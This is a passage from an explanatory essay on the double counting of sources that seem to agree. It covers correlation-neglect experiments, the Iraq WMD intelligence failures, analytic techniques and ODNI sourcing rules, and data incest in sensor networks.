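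Many participants made this mistake, which economists call *correlation neglect*. Bara describes the neglect as systematic, but not all participants showed it, and they differed considerably in how far they corrected for the overlap. Most could do the necessary arithmetic. They mainly struggled to recognise the problem, and their answers improved substantially when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying estimates.

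In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil ran a more natural test using news articles. The articles that agreed either drew on different primary sources (a true consensus) or all relied on the same one (a false consensus). Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that a true consensus was more believable.

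Other results were mixed. *Social influence and informational independence* describes one study in which participants gave less weight to opinions that were not independent, and another in which participants made no such distinction.

Equal confidence in true and false consensus could mean that people give too much credit to four articles with one source, or too little to four articles with different sources. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes investigated this in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). They suspected that participants had doubted whether the different sources were independent. Two economists, for example, may have used the same data.

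Their four experiments supported this explanation. The illusion appeared when the relationship between the sources was unclear. When the researchers made the sources' independence explicit and compared each consensus with a case of no consensus, participants gave more weight to the true consensus than to the false one. People can therefore tell the two apart, but they may not do so unless someone points out the difference.

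Participants might also have had reason to trust the false consensus. If four journalists could each have quoted any economist and all chose the same one, their choice may be the kind of endorsement Coady describes. It carries less weight if the other economists were unavailable or the journalists copied one another's articles. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the journalists had compared several economists and others that an editor had assigned the source.

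### How being heard often creates influence

Correlation neglect can compound when people keep talking to one another. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel modelled this in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003). Everyone in their model starts with an estimate and repeatedly revises it after hearing other people's estimates. They treat what they hear in each round as new information, although much of it repeats earlier rounds. The researchers call this *persuasion bias*.

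In a simple version, ten people start with equally accurate estimates whose errors are independent. One person, the organiser, talks to all nine others, who talk only to the organiser. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with the plain average of their own and those they hear.

After one round, the organiser has the best possible answer, an equal average of all ten initial estimates. But each of the other nine now holds an average of their own initial estimate and the organiser's. When they report these averages, the organiser's initial estimate is part of all nine, and the organiser mistakes it for outside support. After the second round, that estimate makes up 46% of the organiser's opinion, though it should make up only 10%.

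If the conversation continues, all ten people converge on one answer. The organiser's initial estimate makes up about 36% of that answer, and each of the others makes up about 7%. The final answer is only as precise as the average of 5.8 independent estimates, although the group started with ten. The organiser was no more accurate than anyone else and had more influence only because the others heard from them more often.

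The extra weight in this example is plainly an error, as it is in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, because no one checks a claim or chooses a better source. The participants who read news articles are harder to fault. Someone who knows little about an economist can reasonably become more confident when several journalists choose to rely on that economist, if the journalists can judge economists and didn't just follow one another. Such endorsements still justify no more confidence than a good economist's forecast would deserve, unless the reader has reason to think that the journalists checked the forecast itself.

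Shao and colleagues cite these human studies as part of their reason for telling language models to count each source only once. That rule prevents the organiser's kind of influence, but it also discards the work of a newspaper that phoned the suppliers.

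## What did the Iraq weapons inquiries find about sources that seemed to agree?

American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion included reports that shared an origin and reports that shared errors. About a hundred reports on mobile weapons laboratories came from one man, and the few other people who seemed to confirm his story proved unreliable too. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

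Four inquiries examined what went wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people, but the White House refused to show the committee the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning. Britain's Butler Review, led by a former head of the civil service, appeared in July 2004. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, did see some of the daily briefs for its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. The Commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, is the most useful for establishing who was repeating whom, because it traces individual sources in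 detail.

### One engineer and a hundred reports

The biological weapons claim depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who described mobile units for producing biological agents. The Commission withheld the name of the country that handled him, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identified it as Germany. German officers questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's branch for human sources. According to *Case Study*, that service circulated 95 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. CIA analysts also collected his claims at meetings with foreign officials, and the CIA circulated five more reports in 2000, so American readers received one man's account through two agencies.

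Each interview could bring out new details, but every report depended on whether Curveball was telling the truth. Defense HUMINT did not try to find out, because it regarded itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge his credibility. The analysts could judge whether his account was technically plausible, but not whether he had worked where he claimed.

Official language became firmer as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 an intelligence paper attributed the claim to "a single source" and warned that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 a CIA paper stated that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002 CIA director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. The October 2002 estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had judged that it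 could have them.

### Three sources who seemed to confirm the story

The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball there were three, and each had supplied a single report on the subject.

| Source | Report | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Another asylum seeker | June 2001: Iraq had transportable facilities for biological weapons | He contradicted his own statement in October 2003, but Defense HUMINT never recalled the report |
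| A defector introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | Early 2002: Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts used his report again from July |
| A "fourth source" | Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The CIA discovered that he was not the direct source, and a foreign service would not identify the person who was |

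Counting each person once would have reduced Curveball's hundred reports to one, but still left four people who seemed to agree. If each had been right 70% of the time, like the newspapers in the factory example, and their errors had been independent, their agreement would have justified 96.7% confidence. Someone also had to check whether each source should be counted at all.

The agencies counted the fourth source separately without knowing whether its information had a separate origin. While the original informant remained unknown, nobody could rule out that this person had heard the story from Curveball, directly or through someone else.

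Investigators looked for a connection between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress and found none. But the CIA suspected that Curveball had invented his story to win permanent asylum. Any other asylum seeker whose interviewers wanted news of Iraqi weapons would have had the same motive to invent one. That motive could have led both men to give false reports even if their stories had no common origin, though the Commission did not establish that it explains the second man's report.

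An internal memorandum from December 2002 listed CIA analysts' other reasons for trusting Curveball. He gave detailed technical descriptions, and intelligence confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation. American contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked.

The head of the CIA group responsible for relations with Curveball's handlers argued that the evidence about the buildings showed only that he had been there, and that he might have taken other details from public material. An engineer who knew the sites could have described them correctly whether or not they contained weapons.

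Other evidence contradicted Curveball's account. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the path that his mobile units supposedly used. Analysts set the images aside, suggesting that the wall might be a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive them, but it was permanent. Investigators later learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and that he was abroad when, by his account, he saw an accident kill 12 workers in 1998. The CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004.

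### How a known fabricator stayed in use

Defense HUMINT issued its warning about the Iraqi National Congress defector as a separate notice. It did not recall his report or attach the warning to it electronically. Analysts who came across the report therefore had to remember the notice and realise that both concerned the same man, which was not always obvious from a report's text.

His account also reached the October estimate indirectly, through a citation of a *Vanity Fair* article that had quoted him as an unnamed "defector". Even a reader who remembered the warning could have missed that he was the source. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used information from all four sources when he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that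 some of the information came from the man in the notice.

The CIA's own reports were also flawed, because analysts usually could not tell from a series of them whether one source had repeated a claim or several had made it separately. *Case Study* says analysts need "to distinguish corroboration from repetition". The agencies also had no electronic record of which finished assessments relied on which sources, so when a source was discredited, they could not easily find every assessment that relied on it.

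Warnings about Curveball carried less weight for a similar reason. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of his handlers told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other sources. He said that he raised the matter with senior officials once he learned otherwise, shortly before Powell's speech. Tenet and his deputy did not remember any such warnings, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell.

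Correcting the record was slow even after the war. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball had lied was accused of "making waves" and eventually had to leave the office.

### The reports that came before the forgery

In the uranium case, the CIA received the reports before the documents they were based on. A foreign intelligence service gave the agency three reports in late 2001 and early 2002 about a planned sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One offered the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The reports were consistent with reporting from 1999 that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was arranging a visit to Niger. On 9 October 2002, days after the National Intelligence Estimate had repeated the claim, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents that included the supposed agreement.

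The documents surfaced after the reports, so a reader could have taken them for confirmation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, examined them and immediately recognised a forgery. They contained misspelled words, false signatures and wrong official titles, and they mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. *Case Study* adds that the "verbatim text" the CIA had received eight months before the documents surfaced contained the same errors, so whoever wrote it must have worked from the forgery or a copy of it.

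State Department analysts had suspected in October 2002 that the documents were forged. Yet according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the CIA accepted this only in March 2003, four days after the inspectors announced it. The CIA then recalled two of the three reports and reissued the third with a warning, because the third also contained information that was not in the forged papers.

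Some officials still believed they had separate support. The Defense Intelligence Agency pointed to findings by Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador the CIA had sent to Niger, and to a report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin. Both pieces of evidence were weak. A former prime minister of Niger had told Wilson he knew of no contract, though he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and believed it wanted to discuss uranium. An American officer who visited the warehouse saw only what looked like bales of cotton. In June 2003 the CIA told its director that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

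The Butler Review came to a different conclusion about the British evidence. In September 2002 the British government had stated that Iraq "sought" uranium from Africa, without claiming that Iraq had bought any. The review judged this statement well founded. All sides accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and the government had intelligence from several sources that they had gone there to acquire uranium, which made up most of Niger's exports. The review added that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, so the forgery could not undermine that assessment.

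That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the CIA did not have the documents either when it received its three reports, and at least one of those reports still derived from them. To show that the British evidence was separate, someone would have to trace each source to its own access to the facts. The several British sources may well have had such access, but the review did not identify them, so outsiders cannot check.

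The two conclusions also conflict less than they appear to, because a visit and an interest in buying can be real even if the contract is fake. Evidence of the visit and the interest does not establish that there was a contract. In January 2003, President Bush blurred the distinction between national sources by attributing the uranium claim to the British government. His audience could not tell whether the British and American claims originated with different people.

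The Commission warned that when several countries' services unknowingly rely on the same source and exchange reports without naming it, each can mistake the others' reports for confirmation. It considered such sharing one reason Western services appeared so united about Iraq.

### Repetition in the daily briefs

The WMD Commission thought the daily briefs were more misleading than the October estimate. The briefs' striking headlines and "drumbeat of repetition" made it seem that many reports agreed, when the reports came from very few sources. The briefs also used material from a fabricator months after the agencies were warned about him.

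Readers' questions could add to the repetition. If an official asked about an item in the brief, the agencies would usually circulate the answer in the same format. *Case Study* explains that one reader's persistent questions could generate many further items, which might then persuade other readers that the topic was important. The number of reports then reflected Washington officials' curiosity as well as events in Iraq. The Commission saw only a limited selection of the briefs and judged their probable effect from the text, but did not measure how much they increased readers' confidence.

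Satellite photographs were misleading in a similar way. Collection aimed at Iraq's suspected weapons programmes more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, but the analysts did not know by how much. They interpreted the extra pictures as a sign of more activity at ammunition depots, though much of the apparent increase may have resulted from more frequent photography.

### Assessments built on earlier assessments

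Confidence can also grow without repetition if analysts treat each previous assessment as settled, which the Commission called "layering". Suppose analysts are 80% sure that trucks at a depot are moving chemical weapons, and 80% sure that, if so, Iraq has recently enlarged its stockpile. They should be only 64% sure that both are true. If they report 80% confidence in the larger stockpile, they have ignored their doubt about the trucks.

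The October estimate contained such a chain. Its claim that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile within the past year was based mainly on images that seemed to show chemical munitions moving through depots. A later review concluded that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The estimate also did not make clear that its figure for the stockpile's size, up to 500 tons, was based largely on Iraq's production capacity and on gaps in its accounts of old weapons.

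Curveball's reports involved both layering and double counting. A senior analyst told the Commission that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's claims about biological weapons then "pushed" them the other way, because a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. A reader might have thought that the alarming judgements about chemical and biological weapons supported each other, although Curveball's claims had raised analysts' confidence in both.

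### Errors that counting origins would not have fixed

Most agencies misread the most important nuclear evidence, which was Iraq's effort to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. They believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but the US Army's rocket specialists advised that the specifications were excessive for rockets. The specialists later admitted that they had not known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian model it was based on, or comparable American rockets. The CIA relied on their advice, and knowing that everyone was discussing the same tubes would not have corrected the mistake.

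The CIA and the Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but their agreement was misleading because each rejected or found insufficient the evidence the other relied on. Specialists at the Department of Energy did not think the tubes were for centrifuges, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including the Niger reports. The CIA would not have reached it without the tubes. The estimate combined the two positions as the view of "most agencies", which made it look as if two bodies of evidence supported the conclusion.

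Deception is a separate problem. Counting Curveball's hundred reports as one would have limited the damage, but that report would still have been a lie, just as the contract would still have been a forgery however many times it was counted. Agencies need to test a source's access and motives as well as count its reports.

Analysts' expectations introduced a common error even when the evidence had separate origins. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to repeat the mistake. When inspectors failed to find mobile laboratories, a CIA memorandum concluded that they were "well hidden". When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". In the terms of the memo example, the analysts had different documents but shared a reading error. The Los Angeles Times (2005) summarised the Senate committee's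 verdict as "groupthink", saying that CIA analysts could not consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons.

### Would better procedure have given the right answer?

The WMD Commission conceded that an estimate based openly on Iraq's past behaviour would have been "far more defensible" but still wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee likewise observed that skilful analysis can reach completely wrong conclusions and careless analysis can reach completely right ones.

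The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had led a small team that studied the intelligence failure, agreed that analysts had neglected alternative explanations and ignored negative evidence. But his central argument was that correcting these faults would have made them less certain without leading them to the opposite conclusion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had concealed earlier programmes, and continued to obstruct inspectors while his country suffered under sanctions. The most plausible explanation was that he still had something to hide. It was harder to believe that he had destroyed his stockpiles but behaved as if he had not, even though this was true. Jervis added that Israeli intelligence had assigned a team to argue against the prevailing view, and that its arguments failed to persuade.

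He also criticised the inquiries for hindsight. They looked for bad practices in a known failure but did not systematically compare it with cases in which analysts had been right. If the same practices are common in successes, finding them in a failure does not show that they caused it. This objection applies to double counting too. The inquiries documented how repetition could inflate confidence, but a single case cannot show how much lower confidence would have been without it.

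The Commission was less forgiving, and held that the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth. The disagreement is partly about how much the neglected evidence could prove. The wall at Curveball's site was a strong reason to doubt him, but it did little to show that Iraq had no biological weapons anywhere. The executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director recalled that without Curveball the biological assessment had one other human source, "but not much more". Without him, the agencies would probably have returned to their late-1990s view that Iraq could have biological weapons. Leaders considering a war would still not have known that Iraq had disarmed, but they would have had a more accurate picture of how little the agencies knew.

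## Do structured analytic techniques expose shared sources?

Structured analytic techniques are written procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible, so that colleagues can inspect and challenge it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that American analysts long treated them as optional, until a 2004 law made them mandatory after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failures over Iraq. Several include a search for corroboration but give little help in working out whether two reports come from the same source. The best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, can give a copied report twice the weight it deserves.

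### Checking the information and the assumptions

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) includes two techniques that could expose a shared source. One is the Quality of Information Check. According to the summary in *Quality of Information Check*, analysts build a database of their sources by type and date, review each source for accuracy, identify the most critical ones, and check that these have enough corroboration. They also flag any report that an agency has recalled and review the analysis that relied on it. Before the Iraq war, this last step might have stopped analysts from reusing a known fabricator's report.

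The corroboration step is weaker. In the factory example, a database sorted by type and date would list the agency's story and its rewrites as separate press reports, so an analyst looking for corroboration of the story would find the rewrites. The dates help a little, because a report cannot be based on one written later, but the database would need a separate field for each report's origin to show that they all came from the same official.

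The other technique, the Key Assumptions Check, requires analysts to list the assumptions behind their conclusion and question each one. These could include "these reports are independent" and "these two surveys did not sample the same unrepresentative population". The technique can expose shared errors as well as shared origins, but only if someone thinks to list such assumptions. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment suggests that many people would not, since the hard part for participants was noticing the overlap. A checklist that named independence would probably work better than a general instruction to list assumptions.

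### The Admiralty scale

Intelligence officers also grade individual reports. *Intelligence source and information reliability* traces the usual system, often called the Admiralty scale, to John Godfrey, Britain's director of naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War. Officers rate the source's past reliability with a letter from A to E and the information with a number from 1 to 5. They use F or 6 when they have no basis to judge.

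The top grade for information, 1 or "confirmed", requires confirmation by other independent sources. A report that is logical and consistent with other information gets a 2. Independence is the right requirement, but the officer still has to find out whether the sources meet it. The grade also does not record which reports confirmed the information.

Suppose one officer gives the agency's story a 1 because a newspaper carried the same news, and another gives the newspaper's article a 1 because the agency had reported it. A reader now has two "confirmed" reports that both come from one official's statement. If the official retracts the statement, nobody can tell from the grades alone which ones to lower.

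Sources that meet the definition can also share errors. Two asylum seekers who have never met may count as independent even if both invented the same kind of story to win asylum.

### What the US directives require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their finished assessments. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), in its current form since January 2015, requires analysts to provide numbered endnotes. Each note should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. In the factory case, an analyst following this rule would cite the news agency's story instead of the newspapers, so the copies would not appear in the notes.

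The directive also encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst could use it to explain that several reports came from one official, but the statement is optional, and the directive does not define meaningful corroboration.

The directive's broad definitions leave room for double counting. A source can be a person, a document, a quotation or a web page, so a newspaper's rewrite counts as a source, just as the official does. The endnote for an intelligence report may name the agency that published it as the originator, so two agencies' reports from one informant could appear under two originators, much as Curveball's account reached American readers through two agencies.

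Another provision makes corrections easier by requiring agencies to keep each assessment with its full sourcing and submit it to a central library. If an agency withdraws a report, someone can search for the assessments that cite it, which agencies could not easily do before the Iraq war. Outsiders cannot do this because agencies remove the sourcing information before releasing an assessment to the public.

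ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, covers how analysts describe their sources and state their confidence. It lists factors that affect a source's quality, including access, motivation, possible bias and possible deception, all of which an analyst can assess one source at a time. The list omits independence from other sources, yet analysts may base their confidence partly on "the quantity and quality of source material". Ten copies of one report could therefore look like a large quantity. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the director of national intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023.

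### How a duplicated row changes the answer

Richards Heuer of the CIA developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favoured explanation. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and prefers the one whose total is closest to zero.

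Here is a small matrix for the factory:

| Evidence | The factory will close | The factory will stay open |
|---|---|---|
| A news agency quotes an official who expects closure | 2 | −2 |
| The factory has renewed its lease | −2 | 2 |
| The factory is hiring | −1 | 1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −3 | −2 |

The evidence counts less against the factory staying open, so the analyst prefers that hypothesis. A colleague adds a newspaper article about the expected closure, without realising it is a rewrite of the agency's story. The new row has a different name but the same ratings as the first.

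| Rows in the matrix | Total against closure | Total against staying open | Preferred hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | −3 | −2 | Stay open |
| With one rewrite added | −3 | −4 | Close |
| With two rewrites added | −3 | −6 | Close |

The answer has changed, although nobody has learned anything new about the factory. Ignoring positive ratings does not prevent this, because a report that supports one hypothesis usually counts against another.

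Neither of two later steps in the method reliably catches the copy. In one, the analyst removes evidence that does not help to distinguish between the hypotheses. The copy stays in because it distinguishes between them exactly as well as the original. In the other, the analyst tests whether the conclusion would change if a critical piece of evidence were wrong. With one rewrite in the matrix, dropping either news row restores the original answer, which shows that the conclusion is fragile. But with two rewrites, closure remains the preferred hypothesis whichever single row the analyst drops, so the conclusion looks robust even though it depends entirely on one official. The analyst would discover this only by dropping at least two of the three news rows together.

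Shared errors can also distort the tally. The lease and the job advertisements are separate facts, but managers might have arranged both to reassure a lender while they decided the factory's future. The two rows would then count twice against closure, even though they came from the same effort to look confident.

The problem comes from the question analysts answer when they rate each piece of evidence. Mandel and colleagues quote a version from a British Ministry of Defence handbook: "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would the evidence be?" That works for the first row. For each later row, the analyst should ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true *and the earlier evidence were already known*. A faithful rewrite of an earlier report would then get the same rating in both columns, and the analyst would remove it. Analysts can easily miss this comparison because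 the matrix focuses their attention on one row at a time.

### What a trial with analysts found

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly assigned 25 to learn and use it, while the other 25 used any approach they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

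*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers describe one experiment and should not count as two trials.

| Measure | Competing hypotheses | Own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the stated probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
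| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but their conclusions were no more accurate. Their average error was slightly larger, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Random answers would have had an average error of 0.33. Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the method requires.

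The experiment could not show whether the method helps or hurts when reports share a source. All 12 facts about the captured man came from him, so all 12 rows would normally have depended on his honesty. But the researchers told participants that a truth serum had made his answers accurate.

The researchers also calculated the correct answers assuming that the 12 characteristics were conditionally independent within each tribe. They acknowledged that the task did not require this assumption, but found no sign in the analysts' written work that anyone had considered relationships between the characteristics. Nothing in the instructions suggested that they should, so this is only weak evidence about how analysts would treat reports that obviously overlapped.

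Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as one alternative. It would make proper use of the tribes' population shares, which only three of the trained analysts took into account. But a Bayesian calculation that treats every row as independent has the same weakness as the matrix. The correct probability that the man belonged to the Conda tribe was 46%. One of the 12 facts was that he spoke Zimban, a language spoken by 75% of each of two tribes, including the Conda, and 25% of each of the other two. Entering that fact twice would raise the probability to about 66%.

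Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across all 50 analysts. These two steps together reduced the average error by 61%. But averaging reduced only the analysts' own errors, and would not have corrected a lie by the prisoner.

Group members using the matrix can also misread the evidence in the same way. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study by Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of the method. All the groups were biased towards the initially favoured hypothesis, but the bias was stronger when members had started with similar beliefs. The study was too small to establish the size of the effect.

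### Is transparency enough?

The main defence of these techniques is that they show how an analyst reached a conclusion, even if they do not make it more accurate. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide to the method, recommends it for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail". This defence has some merit, because a single accurate conclusion may be due more to luck than to good analysis. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that agencies have used and finds them all imperfect: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker.

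An audit trail exposes shared sources only if it records where each report originally came from. A reviewer of the factory matrix could dispute any of the ratings but could not see that several rows came from the same official. A column for each row's original source would make this obvious, if the analyst could trace the reports.

The trail also has to reflect the analyst's actual reasoning. Nine of the 25 trained analysts in the British experiment reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. A reviewer relying on those matrices would often have misunderstood how the analysts reached their answers.

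Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock warned in 2018 that structured techniques can make judgements less consistent, and that correcting for one bias can produce the opposite bias. The second risk applies to shared sources, because an analyst trained to distrust repetition might dismiss a newspaper's story about a factory as a repeat of earlier reports, even though the newspaper had telephoned the factory's suppliers and obtained new evidence.

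### Citing summaries written by AI

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it also covers AI-generated material. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source and requires analysts to give enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust its output. The software company Babel Street reproduces a sample citation that includes the platform and the prompt.

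This makes the use of AI visible, but it could add to the double counting. If a model summarises three newspaper articles about the factory and an analyst cites both the articles and the summary, readers will see four sources for one official's statement.

The standard's rule for repackaged data is more useful here. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the data, where it is hosted, and any changes made to it. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) similarly requires agencies to make "reasonable efforts" to find the original sources of commercial data. If analysts traced each claim in an AI-written summary to its original source, readers could see which claims had a common origin.

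How to check such summaries is still an open question. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research proposal from the US Air Force's Air University, asks how agencies could verify that the summaries are objective and traceable to their sources. Even a fully traceable summary might hide a shared origin, because every sentence could link correctly to one of the three newspapers without showing that all three had rewritten the same story.

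## How do sensor networks avoid counting a measurement twice?

Engineers who track ships, aircraft or cars work with numbers, unlike intelligence analysts, who have to trace sources through prose. Each station in a sensor network sends out an estimate of an object's position and the variance of its error. Engineers can therefore write exact rules for combining estimates and prove when the stated uncertainty is large enough. The rules differ mainly in how much engineers must know about the errors the estimates share.

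### Adding precisions

Suppose three shore stations measure the position of an anchored ship along a channel, each with a typical error of 30 metres. The variance is 30², or 900. If the errors are independent, the best way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision (1 divided by its variance) and add the precisions:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and P is the variance of the result. Combining the estimates from two stations gives a variance of 450 and a typical error of 21.2 metres. Adding a third station reduces the typical error to 17.3 metres.

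If one measurement counts as one unit of precision, an estimate with n units has a typical error of 30/√n metres. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) uses the term "naïve fusion" for applying this rule to estimates whose errors are correlated.

### How a measurement comes back

If the stations are connected in a ring, station A sends its measurement to B. B adds its own measurement and sends the result to C, which adds its own and sends the result to A.

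C's message correctly gives the plain average of the three measurements, with 3 units of precision. But A still holds its own measurement, which has 1 unit, and C's message doesn't show that it already includes this measurement. If A combines the two by adding their precisions, it gets 4 units from three measurements, and its own measurement has half the weight in the result.

The error grows if the messages keep circulating and each station adds what it receives to what it already has. The table shows station A's estimate after each lap.

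| Laps | Units of precision | Weights of A, B and C | Stated typical error | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 : 1 : 1 | 15.0 m | 18.4 m |
| 2 | 13 | 6 : 4 : 3 | 8.3 m | 18.0 m |
| 3 | 41 | 19 : 13 : 9 | 4.7 m | 18.1 m |

The estimate is nearly as good as the best possible one, which has a typical error of 17.3 metres. But after three laps, A would give a new measurement only 1/42 of the total weight instead of a quarter, so the network will be slow to register the movement if the ship's anchor drags.

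Forsling and colleagues show this effect in a simulation of a road junction, where a car and a truck track a van and exchange their estimates. With naive fusion, the estimated path overshoots when the van turns left, because double counting has made the estimate overconfident and new measurements get too little weight.

This circulation is the *data incest* mentioned earlier, which engineers also call *rumour propagation*. Clark and Campbell warn in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters* that in networks with loops it can make combined estimates overconfident and corrupt the whole system.

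Errors can also be correlated when no measurement has been counted twice. Two sensors may interfere with each other, or two stations may both predict that a ship will continue straight ahead when a gust pushes it sideways. Both predictions are then wrong in the same direction, even if the stations have never exchanged a message. Forsling and colleagues add that prediction errors gradually mix with information the stations have exchanged, so after several steps a method cannot treat the two separately.

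### When the correlation is known

In 1986 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and L. Campo published the best way to combine two estimates whose correlation is known. Let c be the covariance of the two errors, which is the average of their product. For a single coordinate, the second estimate gets a weight of

(P₁ − c) / (P₁ + P₂ − 2c)

and the first gets the rest. The result has a variance of

P₁ − (P₁ − c)² / (P₁ + P₂ − 2c)

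This is the formula that Clemen and Winkler used for economic forecasts. Bar-Shalom and Campo's version also works for several coordinates at once.

Accounting for the covariance between the two estimates solves the ring problem. When C's first message arrives, A's own estimate has a variance of 900 and the message has a variance of 300. A's measurement makes up a third of the message, so the covariance is a third of 900, or 300. The message's weight is then 600/600, or 1, so A should replace its old estimate with C's, and the variance of the result is 300.

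Finding c is difficult. An engineer who is unsure of a variance can safely round it up, but *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) explains that neither rounding up nor rounding down is safe for a covariance, so the guarantee holds only if the covariance is exact. A network of 1,000 vehicles also has 499,500 pairs of estimates, each with its own covariance, and these change with every message.

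### Subtracting what a link has already carried

A *channel filter* needs less information. It keeps a record, for each link between two stations, of the information that both ends already have. When a message arrives, the station subtracts this shared part:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ − 1/P(shared)

Suppose A sends its measurement to B, and B sends back the average of both measurements. A holds 1 unit, the message contains 2, and the record for the link shows that 1 of those came from A. A subtracts that unit and gets the correct total, 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 units.

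In the ring, however, A's measurement reaches C through B. The record for the link between C and A contains nothing to subtract, so A arrives at 4 units again. Channel filters therefore suit networks in which only one route connects any two stations. An engineer could cut the link between C and A to leave only one route, but a failure at B would then disconnect A from C. Avoiding single points of failure is one of the main reasons for building a decentralised network.

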